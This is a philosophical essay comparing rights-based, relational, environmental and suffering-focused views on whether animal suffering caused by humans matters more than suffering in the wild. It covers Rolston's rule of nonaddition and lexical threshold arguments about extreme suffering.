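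People who buy chicken may be in a similar position to the assassin. One order might not change how many birds a company rears, but the customer still takes part in the trade that keeps the sheds full. A customer whose order changes nothing has done nothing wrong if only making a difference matters, but bears some responsibility if helping to produce the suffering matters too.

### What a bystander should prefer

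The arguments so far concern what a person may do and what people owe animals because of their own actions or relationships with them. They do not show that a bystander should prevent torture rather than equal agony from natural causes.

The reason not to torture is agent-relative, like the reason created by a promise. Anna's promise to phone her mother gives her a reason to phone, but no reason to make sure that other people phone theirs. Similarly, a person can have a very strong reason not to torture animals without having any more reason to stop a stranger from torturing them than to stop a disease that causes them equal pain.

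The usual reason for banning torture counts against the easy inference from "torturing is worse than letting suffering happen" to "torture is more urgent to prevent". Some believers in rights would not burn one cat even to save two others from being burned. They object to burning a cat, and are not simply trying to minimise the number of burnings. This objection doesn't settle which of two animals a bystander should save. Someone could consistently hold both that it is wrong to torture and that torture makes the world worse than equal natural suffering does, but the second claim needs its own defence.

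There are often practical reasons for stopping torturers first. A torturer who gets away with it may attack another animal, whereas a rock that has fallen on a goat is unlikely to hurt another. Laws and public criticism can discourage cruelty but can't deter natural harms such as ice storms. Many people also share responsibility for the cruelty they want to stop, because they have paid for it or helped keep it legal. These are good reasons, but they don't apply in every case, and someone who thinks only the sufferers' experience counts can accept them.

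### One dose of painkiller

To test whether a bystander has any further reason, we can remove the practical ones. Imagine that a vet finds two wild goats, each with a shattered leg. A man attacked one with an iron bar, and a rockfall injured the other. The man has since died, so he won't hurt any more animals. The goats are equally frightened, in equal pain and equally likely to recover. The vet had nothing to do with the attack, and she has one dose of painkiller, which is too small to divide. Which goat should get it?

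If only experience counts, the vet has no reason to choose one option over the other. Faria says that a person's interest in not suffering a leg injury is equally strong whether another human or a falling tree causes it.

Regan's theory, as Abbate describes it, seems to favour the goat that the man attacked. That goat is a victim of injustice "at the hands of others", which gives it a claim to assistance that the other goat lacks. But this isn't obviously a claim to the painkiller, because the drug can't undo the violation of the goat's right and can only relieve pain, which both goats have.

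A defender of Regan might say that helping the victim of an attack also expresses a rejection of what the attacker did. This can matter a lot to human victims, who may need to know that others are on their side. But the attacked goat wouldn't understand the message, so it is hard to see why sending it should outweigh the other goat's equal need.

Palmer's theory, by contrast, allows the vet to give the dose to either goat or to neither, because she has not bred, captured or injured them. Palmer could give the beaten goat priority if all humans shared responsibility for what the man did. But she recognises that collective responsibility is disputed, and it would be strange to hold the vet responsible for a crime she knew nothing about. Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory may need a similar assumption. The man was an outsider who attacked a member of a sovereign community, but that gives the vet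 a special duty only if she shares responsibility for what other outsiders do.

Suppose that the man is still alive, regrets the attack and comes back with the only dose. Most people would say that he should treat the goat he injured. Regan and Palmer can both explain why, but someone who thinks that only experience counts must say that he could treat either goat unless his choice had further effects. This version supports the second view, but the man's reason comes from his own act, so it does not apply to the vet.

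People who favour the beaten goat face another problem if the other goat is in slightly more pain. If cruelty gives the vet a substantial extra reason to help, she should sometimes treat the goat that is suffering less. Some people may accept that. Others will say that cruelty matters only when everything else is equal, but then it would hardly ever affect a real decision. For a stranger with no part in the attack, tossing a coin seems the most defensible answer.

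### Rights and duties to help wild animals

Some people who believe in rights or justice for animals do not want to leave wild animals alone. According to *Wild Animal Ethics* (Sebo, 2021), people who reject consequentialism mainly have to decide whether what they owe wild animals depends on where the suffering comes from, how much of it there is and how complex the problem is.

Martha Nussbaum thinks justice requires protecting certain central capabilities, such as bodily health, play and free movement, for each individual animal. According to Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder*, she sees no difference in principle between letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness and letting a child die of one, and considers both unjust. In a 2006 book quoted by Momand (2016), she calls for the "gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". She does not blame predators, but The New Atlantis' *Nature,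 Toothless and Declawed* reports that she would ideally replace their prey with laboratory-grown meat or the meat of humanely killed animals. In *Martha Nussbaum Writes About ‘“Wild” Nature’*, Nussbaum describes her conclusions about wild animals as tentative.

Her theory has to explain how a natural illness can be an injustice. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The right to strive in a changing world*, she holds that an injustice occurs when "wrongful thwarting", whether deliberate or negligent, blocks something important that an animal is striving for. A natural illness might therefore involve an injustice if people who were responsible for looking after the animal, and could have treated it, negligently failed to do so.

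Nussbaum argues that people do have this kind of responsibility, because all land is now "thoroughly under human control". A critical article in Mises Wire quotes the passage, in which she points out that governments run the refuges where many African animals live. The critic fairly objects that this doesn't justify her conclusion about the rest of nature. A park service that already manages a herd of elephants might be negligent if it ignored an easily treatable disease, but it is much less plausible that anyone is neglecting a fish in the deep ocean. Even in the park, human control makes the disease suffering that people allow rather than suffering they inflict.

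In *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen thinks people have a collective duty to research how to help wild animals on a large scale and then to do it cautiously. His view does not rely on human control. He agrees with Palmer that people owe domesticated animals a kind of care that they don't owe wild ones, but he thinks duties of beneficence, or duties to do good to others, don't depend on special relationships. He is a deontologist, so he thinks there are moral limits on what people may do to bring about good results.

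Johannsen's argument also addresses the worry about sovereignty. He agrees that it would be wrong to take away a competent animal's liberty for its own good. But many species produce many young and give each one little care, and most of the young soon die. Most of these infants lack the competence to survive, so helping them, by force if necessary, doesn't override a competent choice. Some kinds of help, such as putting vaccines in bait, involve no force. This is a strong reply to people who object to all intervention as paternalistic, though a defender of sovereignty could say that the community is competent even if its newborn members are not.

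Johannsen still rejects some methods that a utilitarian might accept, such as destroying habitats to prevent the birth of animals with bad lives, because this would mean intentionally killing existing animals whose lives are good. He also thinks beneficence stops being a duty when it requires great sacrifice from the helper. The duty could include research even if nobody yet knows how to intervene safely. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) recommends a precautionary approach to that problem.

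In his later overview, Johannsen describes another way that justice may support helping wild animals. The argument draws on cosmopolitanism, the view that a person's prospects in life should not depend on where they are born. Individuals don't choose their species any more than they choose their nationality. If it is unfair for someone to have a bad life because of their nationality, it may also be unfair for an animal to have one because of its species, even though nobody caused the inequality.

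Milburn isn't sure that people have any duty to reduce the suffering of distant wild animals, and he suspects that any such duty isn't one of justice. He therefore thinks that reducing this suffering is not the state's business, whereas Johannsen would fund it through taxes or a similar mechanism. Milburn also insists that people must not violate one animal's rights to help another, so they may not shoot a lion to save a gazelle. He would put farmed animals first, even if there is more suffering in the wild. This priority makes good sense for a society that runs and profits from farms, but it is harder to defend for someone who has no part in farming and wants to know which animals to help.

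### When people cause wild suffering

People are often partly responsible for what happens to wild animals. In an example from Palmer that Abbate discusses, coyotes lose their dens and hunting grounds to a housing development. The coyotes are wild, but people have made them vulnerable, so on Palmer's theory those people have a duty to assist them.

Climate change makes it harder to tell who owes what to whom. Suppose global warming had dried out the forest where Rowe's fawn burned and made the fire more intense. The fawn's suffering would then be partly natural and partly a side effect of human activity. Any one person whose driving contributed to the warming would be part of the process that led to the suffering, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, but probably would not have made a noticeable difference to the fire.

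Palmer accepts that climate change may create special obligations to most sentient animals. She doesn't think this undermines her theory, because she never objected to helping wild animals on the grounds that it would be too demanding. But she thinks these obligations are probably weaker than those that come from breeding animals to be dependent, since the effects of climate change are less intentional, less predictable and harder to identify. People also have no obligation to provide help that won't work.

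Tying obligations to causes in this way creates a practical problem. A rescuer who finds two koalas with burned paws usually can't find out whether either would have escaped injury in a cooler climate. On Palmer's view, the rescuer may help both, but it is unclear whether anyone owes them help. If only the sufferers' experience counts, the rescuer doesn't need to know what caused the injuries.

Palmer, in *Climate Change and Wild Animals*, compares what different moral theories say about such cases. For people concerned only with welfare, suffering doesn't matter more because humans caused it. What matters is how severe it is and how much anyone can do about it. On a justice-based view, humans owe something to the animals they have harmed, because they could foresee the harm, had alternatives, and benefited from burning fossil fuels at the animals' expense. It is less clear which humans owe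 it, since some have contributed much more to the harm than others. Palmer thinks this is less of a problem in practice because wildlife agencies and charities would usually be the ones helping the animals.

The theories sometimes support the same action. Climate change is helping to dry up the lagoons that tapirs depend on in parts of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and the conservation group WWF has proposed artificial water sources. Tapirs eat plants, so giving them water would help them without obviously hurting other animals.

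Polar bears are a harder case. Sea ice is forming later, so some bears may starve before they can hunt, and scientists have proposed feeding them temporarily. A justice-based view may support this to make up for the harm people have done to the bears. But the bears live mostly on ringed seals, so someone concerned only with welfare has to consider the seals that the surviving bears will kill. People who keep the bears alive may also become partly responsible for those deaths. O'Brien (2023), in *On Our Moral Entanglements with Wild Animals*, notes that Milburn accepts a similar point about people who rehabilitate and release predators.

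The two views disagree in the opposite direction about moving animals to a cooler habitat. If many of the first animals moved would die but later generations would flourish, a welfare-based view could support the move. According to Palmer, a strong rights view would allow it only if staying were so dangerous for those first animals that moving was worth the risk for their own sake.

O'Brien argues that a theory like Palmer's implies far more duties than its supporters expect. He accepts for the sake of argument that duties to assist arise only from relations, and that people today are collectively responsible for domesticated animals because their ancestors domesticated them. But those ancestors also took land from wild animals, brought species to new continents and probably hunted many large herbivores to extinction. In 1859 Thomas Austin had 13 wild rabbits sent to Australia, where there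 are now about 200 million. Foxes and dingoes, which people also introduced, prey on them. O'Brien argues that if people inherit responsibility for dogs, they also inherit it for the rabbits and everything that happens to them.

O'Brien adds that people can be responsible for a harm even if animals are no worse off overall than they would have been otherwise. The thylacine, a marsupial predator, hunted in Australia long before the dingo arrived, and people owed its prey no protection. By bringing in the dingo, people became responsible for killings that may have been no worse than the thylacine killings they replaced. He concludes that people may have collective duties to many wild animals, if not all.

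He admits that parts of this history are speculative, especially the claim that losing large herbivores made life worse for the animals that remained. Someone who finds it absurd to blame people today for what prehistoric hunters did could also reverse the argument and conclude that ancient domestication doesn't create duties either. Palmer could agree without giving up much, because people still breed dogs and chickens and so have duties to those animals whatever their ancestors did. But people also still clear forests and burn coal, so they would have duties to a great many wild animals even under a theory that ignores the distant past.

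## The view that nature sets the measure

People who hold either of the first two views can agree that the burned fawn's suffering is as bad as the burned cat's. Some environmental ethicists deny this, or accept it but deny that anyone should do something about the fawn's suffering. They see pain in nature as part of a process that produced much of what is valuable in living things. Some also use the amount of pain in nature as a standard for judging farms.

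The best-known of them was Holmes Rolston (1932–2025), an American philosopher whom several reference works call the father of environmental ethics. According to *Unnaturally Cruel* (Diehm 2012), he gave two reasons for accepting predation. The first is that the prey's loss is the predator's gain, so anyone who objects to the moose's pain is forgetting the wolf that feeds on it. The second is that predators remove weak and sick animals, which is one of the main ways natural selection works. Antelopes, for example, would hardly be so fast if nothing had chased their ancestors. Rolston thought that evolution tends towards more diverse and complex forms of life.

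Rolston concludes that people have no duty to relieve suffering in wild nature, and that they should often hold back even when this looks callous. Wenz (1989) reports in *Treating Animals Naturally* that Rolston would not save a fawn from a grizzly bear but would save a child from the same bear. The bear violates no rights by eating the child, but other humans would violate the child's rights if they stood by, because they share a culture with the child. This explains why people must save the child, but doesn't show that they have no reason to help the fawn.

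Rolston does favour helping wild animals when people have caused the harm. After a truck mortally wounded a grizzly in Glacier National Park, officials killed the bear to end its suffering. Rolston approved, because trucks had no part in the natural selection that shaped bears. His reasoning apparently implies that officials should have left the bear to die slowly if a rockfall had caused the same injuries. He also approved when vets treated bighorn sheep in Colorado for lungworm. Most people thought domestic sheep had brought the parasite, and others thought building on the bighorns' winter range had made them more vulnerable to it.

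That is hard to defend on evolutionary grounds. A fatally injured bear won't breed again, so a quick death wouldn't interfere with natural selection. Rolston's argument is much more convincing against removing predators from a whole region, which would end the process he values.

### Rolston's rule for using animals

Under Rolston's "homologous principle", people should follow nature. Colorado State University's *Rolston Digital Archives* lists it first among the six basic principles of his work. People who use animals should therefore not make them suffer "more, on average, than might have been their lot in wild nature". Rolston calls this a rule of nonaddition, under which people must not add to the suffering that nature would have caused but don't have to reduce it. The rule also covers farm animals, since he traces their origins to the wild and compares their treatment with that of other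 animals, not of humans.

Rolston adds two limits. The first is that people should not cause pointless pain. Farm animals no longer live under natural selection, so their pain no longer contributes to evolution. In one passage he says that people have a duty to remove such pain "as far as they can". Elsewhere he calls this a weak rule and says that reducing suffering below natural levels "can be commended, but not required". These statements are hard to reconcile, and Diehm thinks the limit has little effect on Rolston's judgements about farming.

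The second limit is that the use must serve a natural need, not a merely cultural one. This allows meat, leather shoes and insulin, but not fur coats worn for status. Wenz finds the distinction arbitrary because culture shapes everything people do, and anyone who can buy a substitute for fur can also buy one for leather. Rolston objects to Jewish and Islamic ritual slaughter because he thinks the extra pain serves only a cultural purpose, yet he writes approvingly of hunting as a "sacrament".

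### A confined hen and a grazing cow

Suppose a beef cow grazes with her herd until a slaughterman stuns and kills her. She has endured bad weather, flies and some hunger, as wild cattle would, and her death was probably no worse than being killed by wolves. Rolston's rule permits this. It also seems to permit a farmer to leave her parasites untreated or let her go hungry in February, as long as wild grazers fare no better on average. Only the ban on pointless pain could rule out such neglect.

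A hen on a factory farm may spend her life in a cage where she can't spread her wings. Wenz thinks the rule should plainly condemn such farming, since many of the animals never move freely, and he criticises Rolston for not saying so. Diehm reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two ways suffering can be unnatural: there may be more of it than in nature, or it may have an unusual cause. Rolston treats the suffering of farm animals as having an ordinary cause, because animals eat one another everywhere. Diehm replies that this considers only the eating, not how farms produce the animals. Some farms cage hens and trim their beaks to stop them injuring one another, which no predator does.

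Farmers also breed hens to depend on them. When Palmer argued that domestication creates special responsibilities, Rolston answered "Amen". He also said that factory farming was not humane, but he never made that judgement part of his theory.

The hen's cage breaks the rule if the kind of suffering matters, but the verdict is less clear if only the amount does. The cage protects her from foxes, cold and hunger, whereas many chicks of her wild relatives, the junglefowl, die young. A year or more of confinement would have to be weighed against a wild life that may be short and end violently, and there is little evidence on how such lives compare.

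Replying to Wenz in *Treating Animals Naturally?*, Rolston (1989) says that treating animals naturally means recognising their "intrinsic animal natures" and their ecological places in the world. The first part helps the hen, because scratching, perching and nesting are part of her nature, but her ecological place is less clear.

### Callicott and the good of the whole

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott proposes a more radical theory in *Animal Liberation* (1980), an essay that criticises the movement of that name. He adopts the "land ethic" of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they help or harm the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Leopold included the soil and water of a place in this community, as well as all its living things. On this view, an individual's value depends on what it contributes to the community. Shooting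 deer can therefore be a duty where they are too numerous, and honeybees have a greater claim to attention than rabbits, even though rabbits probably feel more.

Callicott sees nothing wrong with pain, which he regards mainly as information. A wolf chasing a caribou may feel pain in her feet and chest, and a hiker with a sprained ankle learns from the pain how much weight the ankle can bear. In both examples, the pain is moderate and the sufferer can use it. The burned fawn can't use its pain, and neither can a caged hen with sore feet. So pain can be harmful even though the ability to feel it is useful.

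Callicott considers it wrong to let dairy cows into a shady wood on a steep slope above a trout stream, even though the cows would enjoy it, because they would ruin the wood and the stream. He has less sympathy for confined hens. He calls domestic animals "living artifacts" and says that it makes almost as much sense to speak of the natural behaviour of tables and chairs as of chickens. But a hen, unlike a chair, has experiences, and it will soon start scratching the ground if it is let out of a cage.

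Callicott still condemns factory farming. He claims that farmed animals suffer no more than wild animals do from predators, disease, starvation and cold. Since he finds nothing immoral in wild suffering, he infers that something other than pain must make factory farming wrong, and he thinks the wrong lies in turning living things into machines. He objects to growing tomatoes with chemicals for the same reason. He overlooks the second view's simpler explanation, that factory farming is wrong because people inflict the suffering, whereas nobody inflicts the suffering in the wild.

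The land ethic also applies to humans. Callicott suggests that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, and accepts that a person's moral worth depends on their relation to the whole. Most people would reject this, so they need another reason for treating individual deer as expendable.

Callicott later explained that he drew the contrast so sharply because people routinely confused environmental ethics with animal liberation. Dale Jamieson points out that the two movements share many opponents, such as people who drive whales to extinction or clear rainforest for cattle.

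### Whether nature holds more good than harm

Other environmental ethicists give more weight to individual animals. They argue that natural ecosystems contain more good than harm and that livestock farming does more harm than good. They say that anyone who counts the pain young fish feel when predators eat them should also count the fishes' earlier enjoyment and the benefit to the predators.

Their example on land is the return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park in 1995. More elk died, and the survivors avoided some of the best meadows. But with fewer elk browsing, willows and aspens recovered, which provided food or shelter for beavers, songbirds and many other animals. (Ecologists disagree about how much of the recovery was due to the wolves.)

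Livestock farming looks much worse when judged the same way. It makes billions of animals miserable and uses nearly 80 per cent of the world's farmland, counting pasture and feed crops. Agriculture destroys more wild habitat than anything else. People could get the same nutrients from plants on much less land.

Many of these philosophers are ecocentrists, who value species and ecosystems for their own sake, as well as the animals in them. For an ecocentrist, the variety of life in a forest counts in nature's favour even if most of its animals have bad lives. Someone who thinks only experience matters can't use this argument and has to find out how good or bad wild animals' lives are. A recovering population doesn't settle that, because more animals may also mean more young that starve.

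Even if the total is positive, people might still have reason to reduce the harm. A hospital that saves thousands of lives should try to prevent the infections that patients catch there. Ecocentrists can reply that a gazelle's death and a lion's meal are the same event, so no one can remove the harm and keep the benefit. That is a good answer about predation, but it doesn't cover the fawn, because its five days of pain don't feed any other animal.

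### Mill on nature as a model

The classic objection to taking nature as a guide comes from John Stuart Mill, in *On Nature* (1874). He writes that nearly all the acts for which people hang or go to prison are "nature's every-day performances". Every living thing dies, and many die after long tortures of a kind that only the worst human monsters have deliberately inflicted. Natural forces burn, freeze, starve and poison the good and the bad alike. Anyone who imitated all this would be a criminal, so an act's occurrence in nature can't show that people may do it.

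Rolston has a partial answer. He thinks relations between humans belong to culture and have their own ethics, so he doesn't tell people to treat one another as nature treats them. An environmentalist can also say that Mill's comparison with criminals is misleading, because a storm has no intentions and a lion is not a moral agent.

But the objection still applies to Rolston's rule, which says people may treat animals no worse than nature does. If wild animals often die in agony, that limit is very high. Under the rule, an owner could let a dog go hungry as often as wolves do. Rolston could call that hunger pointless, but then the ban on pointless pain would protect the dog, and that ban doesn't come from nature.

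Callicott answers more boldly that if nature as a whole is good, pain and death are also good. This doesn't follow, because a good whole can have bad parts. People can admire a forest and still think it would be better if no fawn burned in it.

### Sagoff's informed animal

Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, suggests that a wild animal that understood the conditions into which it was born might reasonably prefer to be raised on a farm. It would probably be eaten either way, but on a farm it would have a good chance of living for a year or more. He quotes estimates that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a trout 20,000 fry and a cod a million or more. If numbers stay steady, only about one of the young survives to replace each parent, and the others die from causes such as predators, hunger, disease or cold.

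Sagoff goes on to propose turning national parks into managed farms, heating animals' dens and feeding birds soy protein that looks and smells like worms, though he isn't recommending any of this. He argues that someone who wants to minimise animal suffering has to take these proposals seriously, while an environmentalist has to treat them as a reductio.

An environmentalist can answer that the animal's preference shows only what would be better for that animal. On Sagoff's account, environmentalists respect an ecosystem for its beauty and authenticity, not for how well its members fare. This answer is consistent and explains why someone might protect a wilderness full of suffering. But it doesn't help Rolston, whose rule depends on life in the wild being a fair standard for how much an animal may suffer. If the informed animal would choose the farm, that standard permits a great deal of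 suffering.

The preference also depends on the kind of farm. Sagoff writes of a "barnyard", a word that describes the conditions of a grazing cow better than those of a caged hen. A newborn animal that knew its chances in the wild might still prefer the wild to a whole life in a cage.

### What the rule still needs

To apply Rolston's rule, we need to know which wild animal to compare with the farmed one. A modern hen would soon die in a forest, so her junglefowl relatives are a better comparison than the hen herself in the wild. But breeding has changed hens so much that the two may not suffer from the same things. The cow's wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century.

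The phrase "on average" also needs explaining. Almost all wild trout die very young, so if the average includes every animal born, a fish farmer might be allowed to treat each trout far worse than a rancher may treat a cow, simply because trout have so many young. If the average is of suffering over a whole life, the result could be the opposite, since a fry that dies within days has little time to suffer. Comparing only adults would avoid both results, but it would leave out most of the animals born in the wild.

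The rule also needs a reason for setting the limit at the wild level. Rolston accepts pain in nature because it helps to produce new and more complex forms of life, but a caged hen's pain does not do this. Wenz uses Rolston's own premises to argue against him that people should cause animals to suffer or die only when this is part of natural evolution, or when they have a pressing need such as self-defence. On this view, traditional Inuit may hunt seals because their way of life does not disturb evolution, but people with a supermarket nearby should stop eating meat, including meat from the grazing cow.

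## The view that extreme suffering comes first

Poultry slaughterhouses put dead birds in a tank of hot water to loosen their feathers. Birds that the blade missed go into the tank alive. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) cites a 2013 article for the claim that about a million animals a year boil to death in American slaughterhouses. He also describes a baboon tearing apart the hind legs of a young gazelle that stays conscious for a long time. People inflict the bird's suffering but not the gazelle's. On this view, however, it matters most that both animals suffer extremely, so preventing either death takes priority over helping a bored horse or a hungry deer.

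Someone who thinks only experience counts already agrees that the cause of suffering doesn't change how bad it is. The fourth view adds a claim about how to compare agony with milder pain, and Vinding supports it with the case of Dax Cowart. In 1973 a leaking pipeline filled the air around Cowart's car with propane, which exploded when he and his father tried to start the engine. His father died, and Cowart was severely burned over two thirds of his skin. Doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, and the treatment was about as agonising as the explosion. He later became a lawyer, married and described his life as happy, but he still wished he had died, and he thought no happiness could make up for what he had suffered.

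An accident caused Cowart's burns, and his doctors were trying to help. So if his suffering was as bad as suffering gets, suffering can be that bad without a torturer. But he is one man, and other people with similar burns may judge differently. He may also have been objecting partly to having no say in his treatment, which is a complaint about what people did to him.

Vinding argues for siding with people like Cowart. Someone in bliss might say that the bliss outweighs any agony, while someone in agony says that nothing could outweigh it. They can't both be right, and Vinding thinks sympathy should go to whoever is worst off. A person in agony may be a poor judge, though, because agony leaves no room to think about anything else. Cowart's case partly answers this objection, because he still held the same opinion years later, when he was comfortable.

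### A steep curve or a threshold

Mayerfeld (1999) holds that suffering can be measured and compared between individuals, though never easily. He also thinks that its moral urgency rises faster than its intensity. To put this formally, let f(i) be how bad it is for an animal to suffer for an hour at intensity i. The total badness is the sum of f(i) over every hour that every animal suffers, and doubling the intensity more than doubles the badness:

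f(2i) > 2 × f(i)

Suppose f(i) is i cubed. An hour of pain at intensity 10 then counts 1,000 times as much as an hour at intensity 1, but 1,001 hours of the mild pain would still be worse than one hour of the severe pain. However steeply f rises, enough mild pain always adds up to more than an hour of agony. This is because ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number.

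Vinding defends a stronger view on which mild pains never add up to an agony. In Vinding (2020), *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, he calls one bad thing lexically worse than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. Applied to suffering, this means:

There is some amount of extreme suffering, E, such that for every number n, E is worse than n cases of mild suffering.

One way to model this view is to give each outcome two scores, one for extreme suffering and one for ordinary suffering. The outcome with the lower score for extreme suffering is always better, and ordinary suffering matters only when those scores are equal. The ordering is called "lexical" because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, uses pairs of scores like this for well-being in general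 and distinguishes lexical priority from infinite value. If agony were infinitely bad, a 1 per cent chance of it would be as bad as a 50 per cent chance, but with pairs of scores the 50 per cent chance can count as worse.

Defenders of the stronger view draw the line in different places. Justin Klocksiem draws it low, between discomfort and genuine pain. Brian Tomasik has discussed a threshold based on consent, under which suffering is unbearable if the sufferer can't consent to it even by trying as hard as possible. Vinding adopts this threshold and gives top priority to suffering that meets it and that the sufferer also judges, at that moment, to be too bad for any good to outweigh. Jonathan Leighton argues that the number of pains and the intensity of a pain are different kinds of quantity. A pain that someone rates at 100 isn't made up of a hundred mild pains, so it isn't obvious that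 a hundred mild pains could equal it.

Mayerfeld also accepts something like the stronger view for the worst cases, but he finds it more plausible if the suffering must reach both a certain intensity and a certain duration. A fawn that suffers from burns for five days could then have a priority that a fish swallowed in a second lacks. Vinding replies that people find it hard to imagine a second of the worst suffering without imagining the relief that follows. He suggests that anyone who thinks a second of agony is less bad than some number of headaches multiply both sides by a billion. The agony then lasts more than 30 years, and it may no longer seem less bad than the headaches. If so, the person's judgements about short and long agonies are inconsistent, but the exercise doesn't show which to give up.

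### Whether good lives can make up for agony

Some environmental ethicists defend nature on the grounds that it contains more good than harm. That defence fails if other animals' good lives can't make up for a gazelle's agony. Vinding appeals here to Derek Parfit's compensation principle, that benefits to one person can't compensate for another person's burdens. (Parfit also thought that some people's good lives could make up for some bad lives, and Vinding says he never reconciled the two claims.)

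Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions that don't mention compensation. He calls it lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, and he is more interested in what it would cost to avoid it than in defending it. In the argument, a drab life is one that is almost but not quite worth living. His assumptions are:

1. Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
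2. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Adding the same unaffected individuals to two populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of drab lives.
5. Adding good lives to a population makes things worse if enough drab lives come with them, however good and numerous the good lives are.

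If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of drab ones, then even one tortured life is worse than any number of drab ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 drab lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 drab lives, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

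Now add a trillion wonderful lives to the world. By the fifth assumption, some number of drab lives would be enough to make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all those drab lives, so it would also be enough. If X is the existing population, Y is any group of good lives and T is one tortured life, then:

X is better than X + Y + T

This view seems to imply that it would be better if no one else were ever born, since some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. Vinding accepts that, on his principle, it would have been better if the world had never existed. Mogensen points out that a claim about which outcome is better doesn't settle what people ought to do, and that the threshold might be so extreme that nobody will ever live a life that bad. He still expects many readers to find the conclusion unacceptable.

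The ways to avoid the argument's conclusion also have problems. If some populations can't be ranked, a version of the argument still shows that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. Without the third assumption, whether it is good to have children now could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Anyone who rejects the fourth would probably have to say that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are less bad than a large enough number of drab lives.

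Rejecting the fifth assumption means accepting that some lives are good enough to justify any number of drab ones. Mogensen thinks this could matter a great deal for animals. Most fish fry die very young and may be barely conscious, and he thinks that if the lives of chickens raised for meat are not worth living, they may be only slightly below that threshold. There are about 20 billion chickens alive at any time and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants. Such numbers could make the world bad overall if enough drab lives can always outweigh the good ones. Otherwise, the best human lives might outweigh all the drab ones, but this reasoning would not apply to animals whose lives are much worse than drab.

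Mogensen's argument is about whole lives, whereas Vinding's threshold applies to moments. A gazelle might live well for five years and then spend half an hour being eaten. Its life as a whole would hardly be a tortured one, so Mogensen's conclusion doesn't cover this case, though Vinding's does.

People often support the stronger view with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. Some citizens find this intolerable and leave. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child. Leaving does nothing for the child, but it makes sense as a refusal to take part. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that its misery doesn't produce the city's happiness, although ending the misery would destroy it. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction to this version, whereas Mayerfeld,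 discussing a similar case from William James, says that he still does. The original story therefore can't show that intensity alone matters, because the child is being used as well as suffering terribly.

### From one agony to many itches

The best-known objection to the stronger view is the continuum argument. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how bad pain feels, with the scalded bird at 100 and an itch at 1, and each animal is in pain for one hour. One animal at 100 seems less bad than ten at 99, since the pain is almost the same and ten times as many animals feel it. Likewise, ten at 99 seem less bad than a hundred at 98.

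| Stage | How bad the pain feels | Number of animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (agony) | 1 |
| 2 | 99 | 10 |
| 3 | 98 | 100 |
| 51 | 50 | 10^50 |
| 100 | 1 (an itch) | 10^99 |

If each stage is worse than the one before it, the itches at the end are worse than the agony at the beginning.

Vinding discusses a version that uses heat, starting with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius, then ten days at 490 degrees, and so on down to 10^45 days at 50 degrees. He objects that this version changes the temperature rather than directly changing the experience, and that someone who spent that long at 50 degrees would end up suffering far more than discomfort. This is a good reply to the heat version, but it doesn't work against the version with animals, because there each animal is in pain for only an hour and the scale measures how the pain feels.

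A utilitarian who adds up pain in proportion to its intensity can accept every step and the conclusion. So can someone who holds only the weaker view, though it takes more itches to outweigh the agony. If badness is the cube of intensity, it takes over a million itches instead of over a hundred. Both must still accept that some number of itches would be worse than scalding a bird to death. One defence of this is that people ignore huge numbers because they can't picture them, a bias known as scope neglect. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* answers that people can't picture extreme suffering either, and asks why their failure with numbers should distort their judgement more. Both failures are real, so the feeling that no number of itches could matter as much is weak evidence either way.

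Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin avoid the conclusion by denying that "worse than" is transitive. They can accept that each stage is worse than the one before but deny that the last is worse than the first. But then the stages form a circle, so someone who had to choose one could always find another that was less bad. Mogensen says he can't take this view seriously.

Klocksiem and Vinding each reject a single step. If pain becomes unbearable at 90, Vinding has to say that one animal in pain at 90 is worse than a hundred billion in pain at 89, even though an animal that had felt both might hardly notice the difference. He accepts this kind of result in his book, at least in theory. Klocksiem faces the same problem at a lower point on the scale.

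Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, defends sharp lines. The step from feeling nothing to feeling slight discomfort is also tiny, yet many people would agree that no number of neutral experiences is as bad as a single unpleasant one. Perhaps unbearable pain likewise adds a new kind of badness, for instance by activating a brain circuit that milder pain leaves inactive. The comparison is imperfect, because a neutral experience isn't bad at all, whereas pain at 89 is very bad. The defence would be stronger with evidence that the brain changes in this way at the point where the line is drawn.

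Erik Carlson and Wlodek Rabinowicz have explored another way to avoid the conclusion, in which each further case of the same pain adds less badness than the last. If the first itch counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4, the total never reaches 2. Worse pains would level off in the same way, so at some stage ten times as many animals would no longer make up for the drop in intensity. The view has a serious drawback for anyone who cares about farmed animals, because one more hen with a broken leg would matter less if billions of other hens already had one. Vinding suggests that the discount could apply only when people compare a pain with something worse. Every hen's broken leg would then count equally when people compare farms with one another, but not when they compare broken legs with agony.

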